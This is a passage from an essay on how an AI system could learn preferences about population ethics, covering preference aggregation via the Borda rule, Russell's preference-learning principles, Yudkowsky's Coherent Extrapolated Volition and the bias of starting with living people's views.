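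Even if each person had a stable view, the machine would have to combine the views of people who disagree. Halpern and colleagues examine the usual method of fitting scores to pairwise comparisons. Under idealised conditions, this method ranks options by how often people prefer each one to an alternative drawn at random, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. Under this rule, adding a near-copy of one option can change which option wins. Suppose 55 of 100 people prefer a small, excellent population to a huge one with modest lives. With only those two options, the small population wins. Now suppose a third option is added, the huge population with everyone very slightly worse off, and all 100 people rank it just below the original. The small population still wins 55 per cent of its comparisons, but the huge one wins 45 per cent against the small one and 100 per cent against its near-copy,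 an average of 72.5 per cent, so it now ranks first although nobody has changed their mind. Possible futures have endless near-copies, so the ranking could depend on which ones the designer happened to include.

A developer could use a language model's answers to questions about population instead of surveying people. It is unclear whether those answers would be any more stable than people's, because studies of how language models answer questions about population size or the value of future lives are hard to find. Researchers could test this by giving several models the questions in the table and rewording them in the ways that changed people's answers.

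### Learning how people deliberate

Russell has a partial answer to the problem of unstable replies. He thinks people's choices between incompletely described options are only indirect evidence of their preferences, so it is a bad idea to equate the two. People can also be unsure of their own preferences. Russell has never tried durian, which some people adore and others compare to sewage, so he doesn't know whether he would like it. He can also look at two positions in a game of Go and not know which he prefers, because he can't work out where each would lead.

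Tasting the fruit would settle the first kind of doubt, but doubt about population size is usually more like doubt about the Go positions. Harriet might know exactly how many people would live in each of two futures, and how well, and still be unsure which is better because she hasn't followed the arguments through. To find her considered view, a machine would have to learn how she would think about the question, as well as her first answer.

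One person who discussed the subject with Russell got the impression that he would leave the question to people's considered moral views. On this account, people have preferences about how to deliberate on moral questions, and a machine should learn to deliberate in ways they endorse rather than learn a finished position on population ethics. That person said they might have misunderstood him, so this is weak evidence of what Russell thinks.

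Yudkowsky (2004) develops the idea further in an older proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which describes an objective for what he called Friendly AI. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what humanity as a whole would choose if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to our own ideals and had spent longer growing up together. It would repeat this process and act on the desires that converge. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presents the proposal as an alternative to programming in a particular moral theory, which would face both philosophical and immediate ethical difficulties. Russell thinks the proposal has the same general flavour as his first principle.

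For population ethics, the method would rely on what people would think if they understood the mere addition paradox, knew the impossibility theorems and had as long as they liked to consider them. They might all settle on one theory, or they might agree on a few judgments, such as that it is bad to create people who will suffer terribly, but still disagree about whether a trillion modest lives are better than ten billion excellent ones. An AI that kept only the shared judgments would then have an incomplete ranking and would need some way to choose between options it could not rank.

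LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that values may not converge as one of the proposal's main problems. Philosophers who know the arguments in population ethics still disagree after decades of study, which is some reason to expect this. A defender could answer that the extrapolation would allow far more time than a few decades. The reflection experiments don't settle the matter, because although they moved the average scores in the table by 0.25 to 0.75 points, all in the same direction, this was the effect of one instruction in a short survey. Long reflection might expose problems with the total view that the participants never considered. Eckersley's argument about learned rankings implies that even perfectly consistent thinkers would have to give up at least one attractive principle.

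LessWrong Wiki also reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. He came to think his essay had confused an initial process for deciding what an AI should do with a description of a good world to live in. If the proposal is read as an initial process, it needs no rule about how many people there should be. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky writes that humanity's collective volition might choose to change the process, or to write something other than a Friendly AI.

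### Whose views come first

A process that can revise itself still has to start with particular people. Extrapolating "humanity as a whole" most naturally means extrapolating the people alive when the process begins. A practical reason is that the AI can study only their minds and, through records, those of the dead.

There is also a reason of principle to begin with living people. If the AI included the people of 2200 from the start, the people it consulted would depend on what it decided, and each plan would bring about people who favored it, as both plans for the valley did. Living people do not raise this problem, because they exist whatever the AI does.

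The objection is that starting with the living already decides much of the question, because only they would have a say in how much future people count. A defender can reply that if living people would conclude on reflection that future people should count equally, the AI would count them equally, much as Swiss men voted in 1971 to let women vote in federal elections.

The comparison also shows how much the outcome depends on where the process starts. Swiss men had rejected women's suffrage in 1959, and women could keep campaigning until they won. Suppose 55 per cent of living people would decide, even after ideal reflection, that future people should count only as far as the living care about them. An AI that started with the views of living people would keep that rule. An AI that also included an equal number of representatives for future people from the start would probably reject it.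 The participants in either process could keep approving its starting point, so their approval would not show that the starting point was fair.

### Judges in their own cause

People alive now have an interest in the answer, because counting future people may require them to give something up. Caviola and colleagues asked about imaginary civilisations, so their participants had nothing to lose by favouring a larger one, and their answers don't show what people would say if they had to make sacrifices for it.

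The valley with limited groundwater shows how this could distort the result. Conserving the water leaves each of the 50 living people 1 unit worse off and the later residents 300 units better off in total. Suppose all 50 sincerely believe that they ought to conserve it, but doing the right thing is worth only half a unit to each of them. Even if the machine has learned their preferences correctly, it adds 25 for their moral views, subtracts 50 for their losses, and uses up the water, which all 50 believe is wrong.

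One remedy is to treat moral judgments as judgments rather than preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that the usual methods confuse what people think a norm requires with what they prefer all things considered. They would have AI systems follow standards that suit the systems' social roles and that everyone with a stake in them would negotiate and accept. The valley's residents could agree on a rule against draining the water, and the machine would then follow it even when they were tempted to break it. This would help later residents, but it abandons Russell's first principle, because the machine would no longer aim only to satisfy preferences. Later residents also have a stake in the rule but cannot take part in the negotiation.

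Some developers write down the principles they want a language model to follow in a document often called a constitution. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a document is itself made by combining people's views about principles, and that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict. An instruction to consider future generations would leave much to that discretion. "Future generations" could mean only people who will exist whatever the model advises, or also those whom its advice would bring into existence. The instruction would also have to be weighed against what the user wanted.

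The best reply to the charge of bias is that no alternative avoids it. A designer who builds the total view into a machine is also a living person deciding for people who can't object, and has consulted fewer people. Asking a broad public that has time to reflect and no personal stake at least reduces the influence of any one person's interests or favourite theory.

This reply is strongest where later people can correct mistakes. If the public gets a rule about water or energy wrong, the next generation can change it, as Russell would want. Decisions about how many people will live are harder to correct, because later generations cannot undo lives that people have already lived, and extinction is permanent.
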